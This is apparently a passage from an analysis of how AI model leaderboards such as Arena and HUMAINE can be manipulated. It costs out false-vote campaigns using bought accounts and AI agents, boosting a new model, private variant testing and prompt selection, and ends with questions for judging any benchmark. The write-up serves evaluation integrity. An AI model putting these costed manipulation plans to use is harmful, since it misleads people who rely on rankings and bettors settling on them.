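| Pairwise majority | 50% | Every existing pair keeps its order, but there may be no overall winner |
| Mean win rate | 92% | Other models can change places |

Pairwise majority can fail to produce a winner because the results can form a cycle. If A beats B, a new model C might beat A but lose to B. The researchers found a clear winner on both collections, so there was no cycle at the top of either.

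HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests, originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests had different scoring scales. In 2025 its organisers switched to average scores for HELM Capabilities, partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were on the list. If the results for MMLU also apply to HELM, the switch made it easier to reach first place by training on a few tasks.

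So no rule in the table is the most robust against every attack. Mean win rate suits a benchmark whose questions are public and whose organiser controls which models enter. The plain average is safer when the questions are secret and anyone can submit as many models as they like.

Calculating win rates against a fixed panel of models, as suggested earlier for arenas, might give an organiser both kinds of protection, since each task would still add only a limited amount to a model's score. The panel would need to include strong models, or every leading model would beat the whole panel and the ranking couldn't separate them.

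## A worked assessment of three benchmark designs

A reader can judge how easily someone could manipulate a public ranking in five steps:

1. Write down the claim that a high rank should support.
2. List who can influence the votes, the prompts, the entries, the scoring and what the organiser publishes.
3. For each kind of attacker, estimate the cost of the cheapest manipulation that would work.
4. Compare this cost with what the attacker would gain.
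5. Ask whether anyone would notice, and what exposure would cost the attacker.

The assessment starts with the claim because the same votes can support one claim and not another. For example, DeFi Rate reports that Kalshi and Polymarket will settle their December 2026 contracts using Arena's Text leaderboard with style control removed. Longer, more heavily formatted answers could therefore decide a bet without changing the style-controlled ranking.

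### Two open arenas and a paid panel

The large open arena in this comparison has five million votes, a little fewer than Arena's Text leaderboard had in April 2026. The specialised open arena has 100,000, about as many as the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues attacked. Arena's specialised leaderboards are now bigger, and Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026) lists more than 210,000 votes for code and 248,000 for search in March 2026. The account and labour costs below would therefore at least double on those leaderboards.

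The closed panel is a real benchmark called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built it at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups that differed in age, ethnicity or politics, and weighted the results to match census data. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once. The participant then picked the better model, or a tie, overall and on four specific qualities.

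An AI model monitored the conversations for one-word messages, repeated text and attempts to game the system. The researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. These checks catch people who make no effort, but someone who chats normally and then votes for a model picked in advance would pass them.

Participants earned £9 an hour, and the median session took about 15 minutes. A comparison therefore cost about £2.25, or $3 at an assumed $1.33 to the pound. The researchers collected 119,890 judgements, five per comparison, so they paid about $72,000 in wages for about 24,000 comparisons.

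On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. The panel's results can support a claim about which model people prefer, but they provide little evidence about which is more trustworthy.

### The price of two or three places

The estimates rest on these assumptions:

- The attacker needs false votes equal to 2% of the total. Fleisig and colleagues needed slightly less than that for two or three places, and their scaling test suggests that the share stays about the same in larger arenas.
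- The attacker votes in every battle, so no prompts go to waste.
- Each account takes part in ten battles. In a similar arena, Scale AI found that about 60% of users took part in three or fewer, but that users with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of all battles. Ten would not stand out.
- With weak identity checks, an account costs $0.26, the University of Cambridge figure for verifying a US phone number.
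- With strong checks, an account costs $20, because the attacker has to buy or borrow a verified identity. This price is a guess. For comparison, DomainTools found a shop selling high-trust Google Ads accounts for between £5 and €300.
- An AI agent handles each battle for five cents, and recognising the target costs $440 once.
- On the panel, each person makes one comparison. The recruiter draws people at random from a pool ten times the size of the sample, so the attacker needs ten accounts for every one that gets in. A conversation of six messages costs 30 cents.

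In the specialised arena, 2,000 false votes require 200 accounts. With weak checks, the accounts cost $52, the battles $100 and recognition $440, for a total of $592. In the large arena, 100,000 false votes require 10,000 accounts and cost $8,040 in total, also with weak checks. Strong checks add little to the specialised arena's total in absolute terms, but a great deal to the large arena's.

| | Large open arena | Specialised open arena | Closed paid panel |
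|---|---|---|---|
| What a high rank can show | Visitors prefer the model for everyday chat | Visitors prefer it for one kind of task | US and UK adults prefer it in a short conversation |
| Who votes and writes prompts | Anyone | Anyone | People the organiser recruits |
| Who enters models | Providers, including private variants | Providers, including private variants | The organiser |
| Votes | 5,000,000 | 100,000 | About 24,000 |
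| False votes needed | 100,000 | 2,000 | 480 |
| Cost with weak identity checks | $8,040 | $592 | Not applicable |
| Cost with strong identity checks | $205,440 | $4,540 | $96,584 |
| Cost to a provider that casts no false votes | $500 | $500 | $36,000 |
| Main gain | Publicity, funding and bets | Publicity among specialists | Publicity |
| Would anyone notice false votes? | Probably, if they arrive within a month | Probably, if they arrive within a month | Only if a participant talks or the votes show a pattern |

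With strong checks, the large arena is the most expensive to attack with false votes, followed by the panel and then the specialised arena. The panel's figure is the least certain because nobody appears to have tested such an attack on HUMAINE's public votes, and the 2% comes from a different dataset with twice as many models. If the attacker's accounts could join the panel at will, the cost would fall to about $10,000, which is still between the costs for the two arenas.

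### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the large arena with strong checks.

| Changed assumption | New cost | Compared with $205,440 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired people do the work at 25 cents a battle | $225,440 | 1.1 times as much |
| 1% of votes is enough | $102,940 | Half |
| Each account takes part in only two battles | $1,005,440 | 4.9 times as much |
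| Each account takes part in 100 battles | $25,440 | One-eighth |
| An account costs $0.26 | $8,040 | 1/26 |
| The target is new and has only 1,000 votes | $1,117 | 1/184 |

The target model's age matters most. The 2% estimate comes from an experiment with a fixed set of models, most of which had plenty of votes. A new model with 1,000 votes needs about 66 extra wins to gain 22 points, which would have lifted the tenth model on Arena's Text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 to second. If the new model appears in one battle in five, the attacker needs 330 battles and 33 accounts. The attack would take the same effort in the specialised arena, because the effort depends on the model's own votes and not on the arena's total.

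An arena's size therefore protects established models much better than new ones. However, the 22-point gain fades quickly, to about two points by the time the model has 10,000 votes. An organiser can make this attack far less useful by waiting for more votes before publishing a rank.

The effect of the assumed account price depends on the assumed number of battles per account. At 100 battles per account, the attack costs about 4.5 times as much under strong identity checks as under weak ones. At two battles per account, it costs 55 times as much. Strict identity checks therefore lose most of their value if the organiser lets each account vote without limit.

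### A provider that never casts a false vote

A provider can instead test ten variants of its model in private and release the one with the highest score. With Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes per variant, that takes 10,000 answers. Arena lists a median cost of five cents per task for its top-ranked model, and at that rate the answers would cost $500. This excludes the cost of building the variants and any fee for the tests.

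If the ten variants are equally good, luck alone raises the top score by about 17 points, enough to have moved a model from tenth place to third in November. If their true scores typically differ by 20 points, the top scorer is about 27 points better at winning votes than a variant picked at random, and luck adds another eight points to its score.

None of these figures depends on the arena's total number of votes. With strong checks, false votes cost 45 times as much in the large arena as in the specialised one. Private testing costs the same in both, which moves the large arena from first place to joint last.

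The Text leaderboard does correct lucky scores faster than the specialised arena. Its total rose from 5,781,909 votes on 11 April, as recorded in MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), to 9,241,799 on 22 November, or about 15,000 a day. This rate is rough because Arena added some older votes in between. A new model that appears in one battle in five would collect 3,000 fresh votes in a day, which would reduce a lucky gain of 17 points to about four. If the specialised arena gathers its 100,000 votes over a year, the same correction would take 55 days.

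The panel moves up to first place. Petrova and colleagues chose the models and used publicly available versions with default settings, so a provider had no private trials to choose from. A provider could still imitate the panel, because the researchers released their framework and Prolific recruits participants for other customers. Testing ten variants in 1,000 conversations each would cost $30,000 in wages and, at six messages per conversation, about $6,000 for both models' answers. HUMAINE would score the released model on separate votes, so an advantage in these trials would carry over only if it reflected a real gain in popularity rather than luck.

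Choosing prompts that suit a model is another way to manipulate a ranking without false votes. Some models in the Fleisig experiment moved in the ranking after 500 added prompts. At 25 cents each, 500 prompts would cost $125 in the specialised arena, and the proportional number for the large arena, 25,000, would cost $6,250. The researchers found that as the dataset grew, attacks using prompts or extra models became slightly easier relative to its size. Participants on the panel choose their own topics, but a provider can't decide who takes part.

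### Who would find it worthwhile

In the earlier example, a 1% chance of exposure added $100,000 to a provider's expected cost, which is more than the attack itself costs in every case except the large arena with strong checks. Private testing doesn't add this cost because the rules allow it. A provider that considered only expected cost would therefore spend $500 on variants before spending anything on false accounts.

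A rival's cheapest way to lower a competitor's ranking is to cast false votes against the competitor's model soon after launch, when 33 accounts could be enough. The rival can't use private testing for this. An enthusiast could also afford to cast those votes, or to spend $592 manipulating a specialised arena with weak checks.

A bettor has a reason to attack only the large arena, because the contracts settle on its results. At the earlier example's average profit of 50 cents per contract, the bettor would need about 411,000 contracts to cover the $205,440 attack, more than four times as many as Kalshi's traders exchanged on the top model in October 2026. If the arena's checks were weak, the bettor would need only about 16,000 contracts, which looks feasible.

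Trading volume can make the gain look larger than it is. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* lists $29.0 million in trades on the January 2026 contracts, including $7.5 million on Meituan, which did not win.

The attack on an established model would also be easy to notice. Casting 100,000 false votes in 30 days would add 22% to the Text leaderboard's usual traffic. Spreading them over a year would add less than 2%, but the target might be obsolete by then because providers release new models so often. In the specialised arena, 2,000 votes in a month would add 24%. The 330 battles needed to lift a new model would be much harder to spot among 15,000 a day.

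### What the panel gives up

The panel makes HUMAINE harder to manipulate but limits its breadth. HUMAINE ranked 28 models, while Arena's Text leaderboard covered 427. Each HUMAINE model appeared in about 1,700 comparisons, and giving 427 models as many would cost about $1.1 million in wages. The study also covered only text conversations and two countries.

It is also less realistic, because panel members are paid to think of a question, whereas people visit an arena with one of their own. Only 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations sought technical assistance, while about 30% of Arena's prompts in one large sample concerned programming. Both models also received the same follow-up messages, which made the comparison fair but kept participants from responding fully to either one. The type of judge matters too. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* cites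 research in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated generated text very differently from how school teachers did.

Choosing the judges also gives the organiser more power over the result. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, about as far as the false votes priced above would move it. Weighting the results to match census data leaves the organiser less room to favour a model this way. Open arenas don't avoid the problem, since their voters select themselves. In Scale AI's arena, 58% of users were between 18 and 34.

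The panel isn't independent of the industry either. On its *HUMAINE* page, Prolific presents the leaderboard as a tool for AI labs and model creators, which might also pay Prolific to recruit participants. There is no sign that this affected the ranking, but Prolific, like Arena, has a reason to keep potential customers happy.

Experts cost much more. *ScholarEval* (2025), a study of AI feedback on research ideas, paid experts $25 for each idea they evaluated and another $10 for written comments. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models with professionals on work tasks, had specialists judge unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the specialists agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI's own models were among those tested, so hiring outside experts did not make the benchmark independent.

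High prices keep expert panels small, which gives each judge more influence over the results. At $35 per judgement, HUMAINE's $72,000 would pay for about 2,050 judgements. If each takes an hour, one dishonest expert could supply 2% of them, or 41, in a week. Organisers should limit how many judgements one person makes and have a second expert repeat some of them.

Scale AI chose a compromise between the open arena and the panel. It lets only verified users vote and limits each to one account, but they use the chatbots for their own purposes. It also withholds recent data from outside companies, including any similar data from the past 60 days, which makes it harder to train a model on current prompts. Scale AI acknowledges that its ranking could still be manipulated.

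### Questions to ask of any benchmark

1. What does the organiser claim that a high rank shows? Look for a written statement, then compare it with who voted and what they asked.
2. How many votes does this model have? Arena lists each model's vote count, confidence interval and range of possible ranks. A new model with 1,000 votes deserves much less trust than the size of the leaderboard suggests.
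3. What does it cost to vote a thousand times? Try to open a second account, and look for a limit on votes per account and figures on how many votes people usually cast.
4. How many versions did the provider test, and did the organiser score the released one on fresh votes? A count of private entries and the start date of the votes would answer this. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.
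5. Would the order change with a different mix of prompts or voters? Look for results by topic, language and age group, or for data that lets outsiders calculate them.
6. How many votes would reverse the two places that matter? The organiser can publish this number, and outsiders can calculate it if they have the votes.
7. Has the scoring changed? A dated log should explain each change and its effect. In October 2026, Arena redefined a score for how reliably AI agents use the command line, because the old version gave no credit to agents that made no errors. Many models changed places.
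8. Who pays the organiser, and what do they get? A list of customers among the ranked companies would help, along with the number of private tests each one ran and the number of suspicious votes the organiser removed for each company's models.
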